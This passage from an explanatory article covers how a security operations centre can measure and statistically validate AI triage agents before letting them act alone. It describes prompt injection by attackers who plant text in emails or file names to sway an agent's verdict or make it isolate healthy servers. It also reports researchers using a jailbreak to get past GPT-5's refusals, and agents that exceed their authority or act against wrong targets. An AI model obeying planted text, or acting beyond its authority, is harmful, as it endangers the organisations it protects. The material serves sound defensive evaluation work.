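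One remedy is to weight each malicious alert by the harm the attack could do:

weighted miss rate = total weight of missed alerts ÷ total weight of all malicious alerts

Suppose 90 of the invented SOC's malicious alerts are minor, with a weight of 1 each, and 10 are severe, with a weight of 20 each. The total weight is 290. An agent that misses five of these alerts has an ordinary miss rate of 5%, whether they are minor or severe. Its weighted miss rate is 1.7% if all five are minor and 34.5% if all five are severe.

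The weight of 20 is a judgement, and a different weight would give a different result. The SOC should therefore also report the miss rate for each severity class, which requires no weights. For example, it could report that the agent missed five of ten severe alerts, although ten cases are too few for a precise rate. The severity should come from a completed investigation, not from the agent's own rating, because an agent that underrates an attack would also make its miss look minor.

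One attack can set off several alerts, so the SOC should count missed attacks as well as missed alerts. If five missed alerts are the only signs of one attack, the SOC misses that attack. If they come from five attacks and the agent escalated other alerts from each, the SOC may still catch all five.

### Accuracy and coverage

Some agents can hand a case to an analyst without giving a verdict. This is sensible when the agent is unsure, but it complicates any comparison of scores. Machine-learning researchers call the arrangement selective prediction, and *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to work by Chow in 1970. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) defines two measures, which for simple right-or-wrong decisions amount to:

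coverage = cases the agent decides ÷ all cases

selective risk = wrong decisions ÷ cases the agent decides

The invented agent makes 500 errors in 10,000 decisions, so its accuracy is 95% at full coverage. Suppose 340 of those errors are among the 2,000 hardest alerts, and the SOC now lets the agent hand those alerts to analysts. The agent makes the other 160 errors in the remaining 8,000 decisions, so its accuracy rises to 98% even though it has not become better at judging any alert. Analysts have to spend about 333 hours deciding the 2,000 hard alerts.

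This can still be a good trade, but the 98% alone doesn't show what share of alerts the agent abstained on. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) recommends reporting accuracy together with coverage and the rate of wrong answers the system commits to. In the example, coverage is 80%, and wrong decisions fall from 5% to 1.6% of all alerts. To compare two agents, a SOC can set both to the same coverage, as *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) does when comparing abstention methods.

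Agents with nearly the same accuracy can need different amounts of human help. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 agent systems on 750 clinical audits, in which the agent checks a patient's record against a medical standard. GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To reach 76% reliability with human help, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%, probably because Sonnet 5's stated confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. Clinical audits differ from security alerts, but a SOC has the same reason to test whether an agent hands over the cases it would get wrong.

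Coverage does not measure quality, though vendors sometimes present it that way. *The Autonomous SOC Manifesto* by Shuja (2026), who heads the vendor SIRP Labs, defines an "autonomous action rate" as the share of incidents that the AI resolves from start to finish without human approval or changes. It proposes a target of 70% to 90% for a highly autonomous SOC, which an agent could meet while resolving many incidents wrongly.

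### Verdicts, investigations and actions

An agent can reach the right verdict after a poor investigation. Tsegai and colleagues found that many investigations in their tests ended without the agent finding a single record. Across the five existing methods they studied, these investigations led to 937 correct closures and 211 missed attacks. An empty search may mean nothing happened, or the agent searched the wrong place. Four of the five methods closed at least 88% of attack alerts when their searches found nothing.

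The 937 closures count as successes in every measure defined so far, but the agents had no more evidence for them than for the 211 misses. The agents were mostly right because most of the alerts were benign. Closing alerts the same way would produce more misses in a SOC with more attacks.

Research on related tasks supports this. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) found that when language models judge whether software has a vulnerability, their reasoning contains errors about as often when the verdict is correct as when it is incorrect. *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools* (2026) tested models investigating cyber threats by giving them corrupted tool results. When models without a verification step followed the corrupted evidence, 95% of their explanations cited the number of tools that agreed. An attacker who can corrupt enough tools could therefore steer the verdict.

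A SOC should grade the quality of a sample of investigations separately from the accuracy of their verdicts. The reviewer checks whether the agent searched the right systems for the right period, and whether the evidence supports the conclusion. A search that failed with an error needs its own label, because it isn't evidence that nothing happened.

A correct verdict can also lead to a wrong action. *OpenSec* (2026) tested how four leading models respond to simulated incidents. All four identified the real threat when they acted, but they also acted against the wrong targets, and the paper concludes that the weakness lies "in restraint, not detection". It also measures the share of containment actions for which the agent first fetched trusted evidence about the target. A SOC can use the same measure to find isolations that were correct only by luck.

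### Authority, approval, reversal and speed

An action can be correct and still exceed the agent's authority. *Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) proposes a false-autonomy rate, defined as the "fraction of unauthorized actions executed without escalation". The paper is conceptual and reports no measurements, and its definition leaves the denominator unclear. The most useful denominator for a SOC is the number of cases that required approval. If 20 of the 60 monthly isolations fall outside the agent's limits and it carries out one of them without asking, the rate is 5%. Dividing by all 60 would give 1.7% and make the breach look smaller.

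The false-autonomy rate measures whether an agent stays within its limits, not whether its actions are right. The agent may isolate a compromised server without permission, or isolate a harmless laptop within its limits. An agent that escalates every case also has a perfect rate. Armesto and Kolb therefore pair the false-autonomy rate with an over-escalation rate, the share of cases that the agent escalates despite having authority to act.

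Acceptance rate is easy to collect because the approval system already records each decision. It measures how often reviewers approve the agent's proposals, including when both are wrong or the reviewer doesn't look closely. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) separates approvals without changes from approvals after a correction. If reviewers approve every database query only after correcting its time window, acceptance is 100%, but the agent would repeat the error on every query it ran alone. The SOC should also keep rejected and expired proposals in the denominator, since leaving them out inflates the rate.

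The rollback rate is the share of actions that people later reverse because they were wrong. The SOC has to exclude routine reversals, such as reconnecting a correctly isolated laptop once staff have cleaned it. The rate counts errors that reviewers approved and somebody later noticed, but not errors that go unnoticed or actions that can't be undone. An agent that permanently deletes the wrong emails could therefore have a rollback rate of zero. Jarmak argues that a rising rate of unmodified approvals does not justify promotion if rollbacks are rising too.

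Time to contain measures how long an attacker keeps access, usually from the alert to the response that stops the attack. It captures the main benefit of letting an agent act alone, but it omits wrong isolations and attacks that nobody contained. Suppose analysts contain 50 simple attacks in two minutes each and ten complex ones in three hours each, for an average of about 32 minutes. An agent that contains the simple attacks just as fast but misses the complex ones averages two minutes. The SOC should report the time alongside the number of attacks contained and the wrong-action rate. A longer time also isn't always worse. *OpenSec* counts the steps before the first containment action and treats a higher number as a sign of more investigation.

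### Combining the measures

With so many measures, managers may want a single score. The usual method is to put each measure on a scale from 0 to 100, multiply it by a weight and add the results. The table compares two invented agents in this way:

| Component | Weight | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks caught | 40% | 95 | 70 |
| Benign alerts closed | 20% | 95 | 99 |
| Speed | 20% | 60 | 99 |
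| Acceptance | 20% | 80 | 97 |
| **Weighted score** | | **85** | **87** |

Agent B scores higher than Agent A, although it misses 30 attacks a month and Agent A misses five. Catching attacks already has twice the weight of any other component, but B's speed and popularity with reviewers make up for its misses. A higher weight would reverse this result, but a large enough gain elsewhere could still offset some missed attacks.

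A composite score requires the SOC to state its priorities beforehand, which makes it harder to pick whichever measure favours a preferred agent. It also gives a simple ranking of agents that are all safe enough. The weights are easiest to defend when every component has the same unit, such as expected analyst hours. However, Jarmak argues against merging different failures of oversight into one score, because each needs a different repair and the total would hide which one is needed.

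Shuja assigns a system the level of its weakest dimension rather than an average across dimensions. A system with Level 3 decision-making but Level 1 governance counts as Level 1. This prevents good results elsewhere from hiding a serious weakness, but a minor weakness can lower the system's level as much as a dangerous one.

A separate minimum for safety avoids both problems. Chatrath and colleagues set such a minimum for reliability. They first exclude every oversight policy that falls below it, then choose the cheapest of the rest. In the invented SOC, a rule that an agent must catch at least 90% of attacks would exclude Agent B before anyone compared speed or acceptance. For isolations, the SOC would set a maximum wrong-action rate instead.

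The SOC needs a separate minimum detection rate for the severe attacks it most wants to prevent. An agent that catches all 90 minor alerts and misses all ten severe ones still catches 90% of malicious alerts, so it would pass a 90% minimum for malicious alerts overall. Collecting enough severe attacks to test an agent against the separate minimum will take longer.

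## Collecting evidence before an agent acts alone

A SOC can run an agent on a public benchmark in a day, while evidence from live work takes months to collect. It makes sense to start with the quick tests, because an agent that fails them isn't worth months of analysts' time. The SOC can then replay its own past alerts, run the agent on live alerts without letting its decisions take effect, and finally let it act with approval. The SOC can plant test attacks any time after the agent starts reading live data.

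### Public benchmarks

Most security benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers, cover only part of a SOC agent's job. *CyberSOCEval* (2025), from Meta and the security company CrowdStrike, consists of multiple-choice questions about malware behaviour and threat reports. *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025) describes CyberSOCEval's two scores. Exact match gives credit only if the model picks every correct option and no others. The Jaccard score divides the number of correct options picked by the number of options that are correct, picked or both. If A, B and C are correct and the model picks A and B, exact match is 0 and the Jaccard score is 2/3. The model receives the evidence with each question, so neither score measures whether the model can find evidence itself.

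*ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025) requires the agent to search logs for evidence. The team, which includes Microsoft researchers, simulated eight attacks on a fictional company and collected its logs in 57 database tables. Each question starts from one alert and asks for a detail, such as an account name, that the agent finds by following related records. A correct answer scores 1. A wrong answer scores 0.4 if it contains the finding one step before the solution, 0.16 for the finding two steps before, and so on, and this partial credit adds up. The best average score, 0.606, therefore includes partial credit and is not the share of questions answered correctly. Every question concerns an attack, so the agent never has to recognise a harmless alert.

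*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 25 incidents from training platforms for junior analysts and on triage of 135 alerts. On the incidents, the best model answered 82% of the questions correctly on average, but it got every question right in only eight of the 25. An early mistake often caused later ones, for example when a model failed to extract a malicious file and then couldn't analyse it. GPT-5 also triggered policy-violation errors, which the researchers got around with a jailbreak, a prompt that makes a model ignore its restrictions. A SOC that runs the model without a jailbreak would have to count such refusals as failures.

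*Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) tested models on threat hunting, which means searching raw logs for attacks that no alert has reported. It proposes that a model should find at least half the malicious events for every attacker tactic before it is used unsupervised. Claude Opus 4.6 met that threshold on 5 of 13 tactics, and the other four models met it on none. The result is a good reason not to let those models hunt unsupervised, but it is weaker evidence about triage, where the alert gives the agent a place to start.

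Two benchmarks come closer to triage. In the replay by Tsegai and colleagues, AIDA did well, but five more common ways of organising an agent's work each missed at least 40% of attack alerts. *SIR-Bench*, by Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026), tested an agent built by their employer, Amazon Web Services. They took 129 patterns from past incidents and staged 794 variations of them in cloud accounts.

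| Benchmark | Task | Size | Best published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Find a detail of a known attack | 589 test questions | Average score of 0.606 (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| Jajodia and colleagues | Answer linked questions about an incident | 25 incidents, 229 questions | 8 incidents fully solved (Claude 4.5 Sonnet) |
| Chona and colleagues | Find malicious events without an alert | 26 simulated campaigns | 3.8% of malicious events found (Claude Opus 4.6) |
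| Tsegai and colleagues | Close or escalate an alert | 1,247 alerts | 3.1% of attack alerts missed, 1.2% of benign alerts escalated (AIDA) |
| Begimher and colleagues | Close or escalate a cloud alert | 794 cases | 2.9% of attacks missed, 26.6% of benign alerts escalated (Amazon's agent) |

Several of these results come from models released in 2025, and newer models would probably do better. The difference between benchmark alerts and a SOC's own is a more lasting problem. Benign alerts make up 40% of the Amazon cases and 99% of the invented SOC's queue. With Amazon's error rates, the invented SOC would get about 97 correct escalations a month and 2,630 needless ones, so only 3.6% of its escalations would be correct. The paper's breakdown by attack type implies that the agent would needlessly escalate even more, about 31% of benign alerts. Begimher and colleagues compare their agent with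 human analysts, who they say catch 85% to 90% of attacks, but those figures come from general operational data, not from analysts working on the same cases.

A test can also be easier than it looks. In the sample that Tsegai and colleagues used, 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two detection rules for web-server errors, and neither rule produced a single benign alert. A one-line script that escalated every alert from those two rules and closed the rest would have missed five attack alerts and escalated no benign ones. AIDA missed seven attack alerts and escalated twelve benign ones. The agents had no access to this pattern, so their results are still some evidence of how well they investigate. But harmless web errors are common at most companies, and the test contains no benign alerts from these rules.

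Some published tests are too small to support conclusions. In *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a language-model agent triaged all six synthetic alerts correctly, while fixed rules missed one and so caught only 75% of the malicious alerts.

Vendors' accuracy claims often come with even less detail. According to CIO Influence, Simbian's chief executive, Ambuj Kumar, said that his company reaches "95% accuracy in production enterprise environments". The quoted statement includes neither a test set nor a labelling method. Kumar also co-wrote the threat-hunting benchmark with two others, and he argues that models need the kind of additional software his company builds. Amazon's researchers, by contrast, describe how they made and labelled their cases and plan to release them, so others may eventually be able to check the result.

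A SOC can use benchmarks to rule out weak models and find questions for its own tests, but it can't use them to justify promoting an agent, because no benchmark contains the SOC's own systems, users or detection rules.

### Replaying the SOC's own alerts

In a replay, the SOC runs the agent on alerts its analysts have already handled. Engineers load the old logs into a separate copy of the SIEM, give the agent one alert at a time, record its searches and verdict, and compare the verdict with a label. Tsegai and colleagues' setup is a useful model. They kept the original times and machine names so agents could search the surrounding activity, and they stored the labels where the agents couldn't query them.

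A replay can cover thousands of alerts in days, and the SOC can repeat it after every change to the agent. It shows how the agent handles local oddities, such as a backup program that looks like an attacker copying files. It can't include attacks that nobody discovered, and it can't show what would have happened if the agent had acted. If the agent proposes isolating a laptop, for example, the recording still shows what the attacker did with the laptop connected.

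The result isn't valid evidence if the agent can find the answer in information it wouldn't have in live work. This is called leakage, and old tickets are the most likely cause. Deleting the verdict from a ticket isn't enough, because the ticket may still have a raised priority or a link to an incident report. Other systems can also reveal the answer. The staff directory may show that someone disabled the user's account an hour after the alert, and a reputation service may now list an address as malicious that it had no record of when the alert fired. The agent should see only what existed when it would have made its decision. For outside services, this means using saved results from that day or switching the lookup off.

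Engineers can check for leakage by repeating some cases with the relevant logs removed. If the agent still gives details of the attacker's actions that aren't in the alert, the information is coming from somewhere else.

The model may also have read about an incident during training. This is a serious risk with public incidents, including the ones Jajodia and colleagues used, because people publish solutions to training exercises online. The researchers reworded the scenarios, removed company and user names, and gave the files neutral names. They also tested some models on exercises published after the models' training data ended. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 60% of those questions, compared with 71% on the main benchmark, and GPT-4o answered 37%, compared with 58%. The models may have scored lower because they hadn't seen the newer exercises in training, but those exercises were all about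 network traffic, so they may have been harder. A SOC's private incidents are less likely to be in the training data, unless it has published them or its vendor trains on customer data, and recent incidents are the safest choice.

Tuning the agent creates a similar problem. If engineers adjust its instructions until it does well on the March alerts, a good score on those alerts proves little. Tsegai and colleagues set aside 170 alerts for tuning and kept them out of the reported results. A SOC can do better by tuning on one period and testing on a later one, because the alerts the agent handles in live work will also arrive after tuning ends.

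### Labelling the cases

The verdict in an old ticket is a poor label for grading an agent, because the analyst may have been wrong or in a hurry. If the SOC uses that verdict anyway, it will mark an agent correct for repeating the analyst's mistake and wrong for catching it.

Reviewers should also label cases without seeing the agent's answer. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025), who works at Microsoft, tested how much that answer influences people. Bono randomly divided 167 security analysts into three groups and had them triage emails that employees had reported as suspicious. One group saw the verdicts of Microsoft's phishing agent, and another worked without the agent. Each queue contained one malicious email for which Bono had changed the agent's verdict to harmless and added a plausible reason. Among the analysts who saw the verdict, 46% missed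 that email, compared with 17% of those without the agent. Part of the gap may come from the order of the emails, since the analysts with the agent first saw the emails it had flagged as malicious.

A SOC can label its cases in five steps:

1. A reviewer reads the alert, the logs and any local context, without seeing the agent's answer or the old verdict. The reviewer labels the case malicious, benign or undetermined, and records its severity and the reason.
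2. A second reader labels the case separately. If time is short, the second reader takes every case the first reviewer didn't call benign, plus a random share of the benign ones.
3. A senior analyst settles disagreements and writes down what decided them.
4. If the evidence can't settle a case, it stays undetermined.
5. When an incident comes to light later, the SOC corrects the labels of all related alerts, keeps the old labels on file and recalculates the agent's results.

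Begimher and colleagues used a lighter version of this procedure. One engineer labelled each case, another reviewed the label, and the two discussed the roughly 8% of cases where they disagreed. That was reasonable because they had staged the attacks themselves. A SOC usually doesn't know the correct label beforehand, so it has a greater need for two people to judge each case independently.

The undetermined label prevents reviewers from guessing, but the SOC can't drop those cases. Suppose the example agent closes 5 of 100 malicious alerts and 20 alerts that reviewers labeled undetermined. Its miss rate is 5% if all 20 were benign and 21% (25 of 120) if all were malicious. The SOC should report both figures. If the gap is large enough to change the decision, the SOC needs better logs or more investigation before it promotes the agent.

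Some alerts are ambiguous however carefully people read them. Tsegai and colleagues found three attack alerts whose log lines differed from benign ones only in the time and a process number. AIDA missed all three. Reviewers would need information about the surrounding activity or the organisation to tell them apart, so they should have access to both.

For isolations, the SOC should record both whether isolating the machine was justified by what it knew at the time and whether the machine turned out to be compromised. A laptop may prove clean after two days of forensic work even though isolating it was sensible. Judging the agent only by the final outcome would penalize reasonable caution, but the SOC still needs that outcome to count how many employees lost the use of a clean machine.

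The most recent labels are also provisional. The supercomputing centre in Illinois failed to detect about a third of the successful attacks against it on the day they happened, so some of the alerts now marked benign will turn out to be part of an attack.

### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the agent receives live alerts at the same time as the analysts, but its verdicts have no effect and go into a store that the analysts can't see. The agent works with the same late logs, failed searches and newly installed systems as the analysts. Leakage is less of a danger than in a replay because the outcome hasn't happened yet. The agent still has to record its verdict before the analysts write theirs in the ticket, or it may read their answer.

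Suppose the invented SOC runs a new version of its agent in shadow mode for a month. The analysts escalate 700 of the 10,000 alerts and the agent escalates 590:

| | Analysts escalate | Analysts close |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent escalates** | 450 | 140 |
| **Agent closes** | 250 | 9,160 |

The agent and the analysts agree on 96% of alerts, but an agent that closed everything would agree with them on 93%. The SOC learns more by labelling the 390 disagreements, which would take about 65 hours at ten minutes each. Labelling only the disagreements would miss any attack that both the agent and the analysts closed, because it would be among the 9,160 alerts on which they agree.

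Labelling all of those would take more than 1,500 hours, so the SOC has to sample. A purely random sample would be mostly routine alerts. Among the benign alerts that Tsegai and colleagues tested, 96% came from three detection rules, and the largest group was ordinary mail logins. The SOC should instead divide the alerts by type and severity, and sample more heavily where a miss would do the most damage.

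Suppose 360 of the 9,160 alerts involve servers or administrator accounts. The SOC labels all 360, plus a random 550 of the other 8,800, which takes about 152 hours. It finds two attacks in the first group and one in the second. Each alert sampled from the second group represents 16 alerts (8,800 ÷ 550), so the estimate is 2 + 16 = 18 missed attacks. Treating the 910 labelled alerts as one random sample would give 30, because the SOC deliberately labelled a larger share of the alerts that were most likely to matter. The estimate of 18 is still rough, since it would drop to 2 if the random sample had not included that one attack.

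The most serious types of attack may not occur in a given month. The SOC can keep labelling every alert of those types for longer, and when it has no cases, it should say so instead of reporting a miss rate of zero.

Shadow mode can't show what would happen if the agent handled an alert alone. When an analyst disables a stolen account, the attack stops, and the agent never has to deal with the attack's later stages. The SOC can compare the machines the agent would have isolated with those that needed isolating, but it won't see the disruption those isolations would have caused. An analyst can ask each machine's owner what would have stopped working, though owners don't always know until it happens.

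### Acting with approval

Once the agent does well in shadow mode, the SOC can let it act with approval (L2). This shows things that earlier tests can't, such as whether the agent's account has the right permissions, whether the machine really disconnects and how quickly the help desk can reconnect it.

The results still measure the agent and the reviewer together, and Bono's trial suggests that the reviewer also adopts some of the agent's mistakes. The SOC can correct for this by having another analyst judge some proposals from the evidence alone. With 60 proposals a month, that analyst could reasonably judge all of them, which would take about ten hours. The analyst should also receive some cases in which the agent proposed nothing, or the SOC won't notice compromised machines that the agent left connected. Mixing the two kinds of case also prevents the analyst from guessing what the agent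 decided.

The delay before approval can make the agent look better or worse than it is. Suppose the agent proposes isolating a machine at 3:40 and an analyst approves it at 4:10, after new logs have confirmed the attack. An agent acting alone would have isolated the machine at 3:40, on weaker evidence. The reviewer should judge the proposal on the evidence available at 3:40.

Bono argues from his trial that the phishing agent should close emails it considers harmless without human review, because analysts who see its verdict mostly agree with it anyway. This would save labour, but the analysts who saw the verdict also missed far more of the agent's errors, so the trial supports hiding the verdict from reviewers at least as strongly. However, the analysts who worked without the agent wrongly flagged about 35% of the harmless emails. For most SOCs, having people check a random sample without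 seeing the verdicts is a sensible compromise between reviewing everything and reviewing nothing.

The same trial shows that a small test can lead a SOC to overestimate an agent's accuracy. The agent correctly judged all 93 emails in the original test set, 11 of which were malicious. In Microsoft's own measurements on large random samples, its precision and the share of malicious emails it caught were both around 80%.

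Most other studies of AI in working SOCs measure how useful people find it. For *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), Banstola, Irving and colleagues spent 14 months in a university's SOC, where two of them worked as analysts. They built an agent that gathers evidence and drafts reports but can't change anything, and other analysts used it during the last four months. In more than 90% of cases, analysts reused its output in the report that closed the ticket. The researchers estimate that the heaviest users spent 30% to 50% less time than they said the work took by hand.

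Use of the agent was voluntary, and there was no control group. Reuse also has much the same weakness as the acceptance rate, because an analyst can copy a wrong conclusion as easily as a right one. Two findings are still useful for a SOC at this stage. Analysts relied on the agent more when they could check its evidence quickly, such as from screenshots of each lookup. They also wrote their own versions of its instructions. That may have made the agent more helpful, but in a promotion test each analyst would be supervising a slightly different agent. The SOC should therefore use a single, unchanged version of the instructions while it collects evidence.

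The Cloud Security Alliance's *New CSA Study Finds AI Improves Analyst Accuracy Speed and Consistency* (2025) reports larger benefits. Analysts with AI help finished investigations 45% to 61% faster and were 22% to 29% more accurate than those without. The alliance ran the study with Dropzone AI, which makes the product being tested. According to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes Beyond the Hype* (2025), the study randomly assigned 148 participants to work with or without the product, and each investigated two alerts. Random assignment makes the comparison stronger than the one at the university, but two alerts are a very small sample. The study also measured people with an assistant, so it provides no error rate for an agent working alone.

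### Planting test attacks

A SOC may wait months for a serious attack, and even then it may not know exactly what the attacker did. In a planted attack, testers carry out a harmless version of a real technique on the organisation's own systems, so the SOC knows the right answer beforehand. Planting attacks is often the only way to get enough severe cases.

The testers first agree with a small group of managers on the techniques, the machines and the time. They record each step as they perform it and check whether it set off an alert. Analysts on shift shouldn't know about the test, but someone who does know must be able to stop the response before it isolates a machine the business needs. Afterwards, the testers remove their files and accounts, and the SOC compares the agent's decisions with the testers' record.

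Suppose the invented SOC plants 20 attacks in a quarter. Four set off no alert, and the agent escalates 15 of the other 16. The agent's miss rate is 1 in 16, or about 6%, but the organisation misses 5 of the 20 attacks. Retraining the agent would not help catch four of those five, which need better detection rules.

An agent may learn to recognise planted attacks if the testers always use the same laptop or a well-known attack tool. Begimher and colleagues used a language model to vary the names, regions, timing and techniques in their staged attacks. Engineers then rejected about 15% of the variations because the sequence was unrealistic or left too little evidence. A SOC can use the same method, but twenty variations of one attack shouldn't count as twenty different attacks.

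The testers should also plant harmless activity that looks like an attack. Otherwise, an agent could catch every planted attack by escalating or isolating everything. Begimher and colleagues used ordinary administrative work and files that their owners had made public on purpose. In the cases that tested for malicious file execution, Amazon's agent recognised only 48% of the benign ones. The researchers attribute this to their logs, which recorded what happened in the cloud account but not inside each machine. Missing those records is a serious weakness for an agent that isolates workstations, because they could show that a machine is harmless.

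The SOC can't use even a good set of planted attacks to estimate how often the agent is wrong in normal work. The testers decide how many attacks to plant and how hard they are, so the miss rate applies only to those attacks. The test is most useful as a minimum requirement, such as catching every planted attempt to take over an administrator account.

### Attackers who write to the agent

All these tests make the agent look better than it is if the test attacker doesn't know that an agent is reading the logs. A real attacker can use prompt injection to give the agent instructions, or make the attack look harmless, for instance by saying in an email or file name that it is part of an approved test.

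Published accuracy figures mostly leave this out. Begimher and colleagues list tests against prompt injection as future work. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a literature survey, calls for controls against such attacks and for benchmarks that resemble real working conditions. The earlier study in which models accepted corrupted tool results is reason for concern. Tsegai and colleagues warn that AIDA may also decide wrongly when an attacker has influenced the evidence, and they recommend human review for high-impact decisions.

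The SOC can measure the effect of misleading text by running each test attack twice, once unchanged and once with the text added. Suppose the agent escalates 47 of 50 attacks without the text, but only 38 of those 47 with it. The text has then changed the verdict in 9 of 47 cases, or 19%. The agent's miss rate without the text is 6%, so that rate alone would badly understate the danger.

An average over many texts can still understate the risk. An attacker can try different wordings and keep the one that works, so the SOC should also report the result for the most effective text. It should test the opposite trick as well, in which the text tries to make the agent isolate a healthy machine. An agent that can isolate servers on its own would give an attacker an easy way to shut them down.

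These tests should run in an isolated environment, with an agent account that can't reach real systems, because they check whether the agent will do something it shouldn't. Testers should record every action the agent attempts as well as its final verdict. If a test scores only verdicts, an agent that correctly escalates a phishing email will pass even if it first followed instructions in the email to open a link or search a mailbox.

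## How many cases the evidence needs

An agent that makes no mistakes in ten cases may still have a high error rate. If it errs one time in five, it has about an 11% chance of getting ten cases in a row right. A SOC therefore has to work out how many cases would make such luck unlikely. The number depends on the error rate the SOC can accept, how many errors it finds, and whether the cases are independent.

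### The clean-run bound

A clean run is a series of consecutive cases in which nobody recorded a failure. If the agent fails in a share ε of all cases and the cases are independent, its chance of N successes in a row is (1 − ε)^N. The 95% upper confidence bound is the failure rate at which that chance is exactly 5%:

(1 − ε)^N = 0.05

Any higher failure rate would make the clean run even less likely, so the SOC rules those rates out. Solving for N gives:

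N = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − ε)

For a bound of 5%, this is −2.996 / −0.0513 = 58.4, so the SOC needs 59 clean cases. The last two columns of the table use the invented SOC's monthly volumes:

| Upper bound on the failure rate | Clean cases | Time at 60 proposed isolations a month | Time at 100 malicious alerts a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 2 weeks | 9 days |
| 5% | 59 | 1 month | 18 days |
| 1% | 299 | 5 months | 3 months |
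| 0.1% | 2,995 | 50 months | 30 months |

For small failure rates, the bound is close to 3/N, which statisticians call the rule of three. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computer networks, uses this rule to plan the number of test runs. Its testers need a few hundred runs under each condition to claim that an agent does damage in fewer than 1% of runs.

### What ten clean approvals show

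In *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, Taneja and Weber (2026) apply the formula to the common practice of promoting an agent after ten clean approvals. They work for Pheo, which sells a tool that checks each command before an agent runs it. The tool counts how many times in a row a person has approved the agent's requests for each kind of action on each resource.

If an agent's first ten approved actions all succeed, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or 25.9%. That is not enough evidence to rule out an agent that fails a quarter of the time. The bound is different from the chance that the next action fails, which is 1 in 12, or 8.3%, if every failure rate was equally likely beforehand.

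Taneja and Weber propose a tolerable failure rate for each group of actions and calculate the approvals it would take:

| Actions | Tolerable failure rate | Clean approvals in a row | Expected approvals in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, documentation, tests | 10% | 29 | 202 |
| Ordinary shell commands | 5% | 59 | 392 |
| Business logic, dependencies, merges | 2% | 149 | 965 |
| A stricter tolerance, for illustration | 0.5% | 598 | 3,807 |

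The last column is much larger because the tool sets the count back to zero whenever a person rejects a request. If p is the agent's success rate, the expected number of approvals before it reaches N in a row is:

(1 − p^N) / [(1 − p)p^N]

Taneja and Weber assume that the agent fails exactly as often as the tolerance allows, which overstates how many approvals a better agent would need. By the same formula, an agent that fails 1% of the time would reach 59 successes in a row after about 81 approvals, not 392.

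If the count resets after each failure, an agent that fails 5% of the time will eventually pass 59 cases in a row, because it gets as many attempts as it needs. A clean run after several resets is therefore weaker evidence than a clean run on 59 cases chosen in advance.

The company's commercial interest matters little here because the formula is standard and anyone can check the arithmetic. The paper also discloses that the tool still ships with a threshold of ten and its count includes only actions a reviewer let through.

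Small failure rates also add up. At 0.5%, an agent that takes 1,000 actions on its own will make about five mistakes. Taneja and Weber advise organisations with a limit on total failures to start from that limit. If the invented SOC can accept an average of one wrong isolation per quarter, its tolerance is 1 in 180, or 0.56%. Showing that the agent stays within this tolerance takes 538 clean cases, which is nine months of proposals.

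When a SOC tests many action classes separately, some may pass by chance. If an agent failed at exactly the tolerable rate in each of 100 classes, about five would still pass a 95% test. The SOC can use a stricter confidence level for each class, but each class will then need more cases.

### Counting failures instead of starting again

A SOC can avoid resets by deciding before it starts how many cases it will use and how many failures it will allow. To show a failure rate below 5% with 95% confidence, it needs 59 cases if it allows no failures, 93 if it allows one and 124 if it allows two. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests control software in simulation, reports 45, 77 and 105 cases for the same numbers of failures at 90% confidence.

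Once the results are in, an exact binomial interval gives the range of success rates that fit them. If an agent is right in 96 of 100 cases, the 95% interval runs from about 90.1% to 98.9%. An agent with a true accuracy of 90.1% would have only a 2.5% chance of doing this well or better, and one with a true accuracy of 98.9% would have only a 2.5% chance of doing this badly or worse. Because the interval extends below 95%, the SOC can't claim that the agent is more than 95% accurate.

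Statisticians call this the Clopper–Pearson interval. The simpler textbook formula gives 92.2% to 99.8% for the same data, which is too optimistic at the lower end. It breaks down for a run with no failures, where it gives an interval of zero width, implying certainty that the agent never fails.

Judging the agent by the lower end of the interval can reverse a decision. In the clinical audits by Chatrath and colleagues, the model GLM-5.2 handled 89% of the cases alone, and the researchers assumed that people would resolve 90% of the rest correctly. On 375 cases the team had set aside, the combined reliability was 76.2%, just above the 76% target. The lower end of the interval was 72.5%, so the arrangement didn't qualify.

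### The chance of recognising a good agent

The calculations so far limit the risk of promoting a bad agent, but a SOC can also reject a good one. A test's power is the chance that an agent that meets the standard will pass. Tests that require a clean run have low power. An agent with a true failure rate of 1% has only a 55% chance of completing 59 cases without a failure, so the SOC would reject it almost half the time.

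To plan for a given power, the SOC needs the accuracy it requires, p0, and a guess at the agent's true accuracy, p1. For a one-sided 5% test with 80% power, the usual approximation is:

n = [(1.645√(p0(1 − p0)) + 0.842√(p1(1 − p1))) / (p1 − p0)]²

With p0 = 0.95 and p1 = 0.97, the numerator is 0.359 + 0.144, or about 0.502. Dividing by 0.02 gives 25.1, and squaring that gives about 630 cases. The invented SOC would need more than ten months to collect that many isolation proposals.

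The gap between the agent's true accuracy and the required accuracy has the largest effect. If the agent's true accuracy is 99%, about 120 cases are enough, although the approximation is rough that close to 100%. If its true accuracy is 96%, the SOC needs about 2,740. Improving the agent first may take less work than collecting thousands of cases to prove that it barely meets the standard.

Chatrath and colleagues also found that a margin helps. When they chose how much human review each agent should get, they aimed five percentage points above the reliability target. Across the range of targets they tried, 95% of the arrangements later qualified with that margin, compared with 46% without it.

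### Rare attacks

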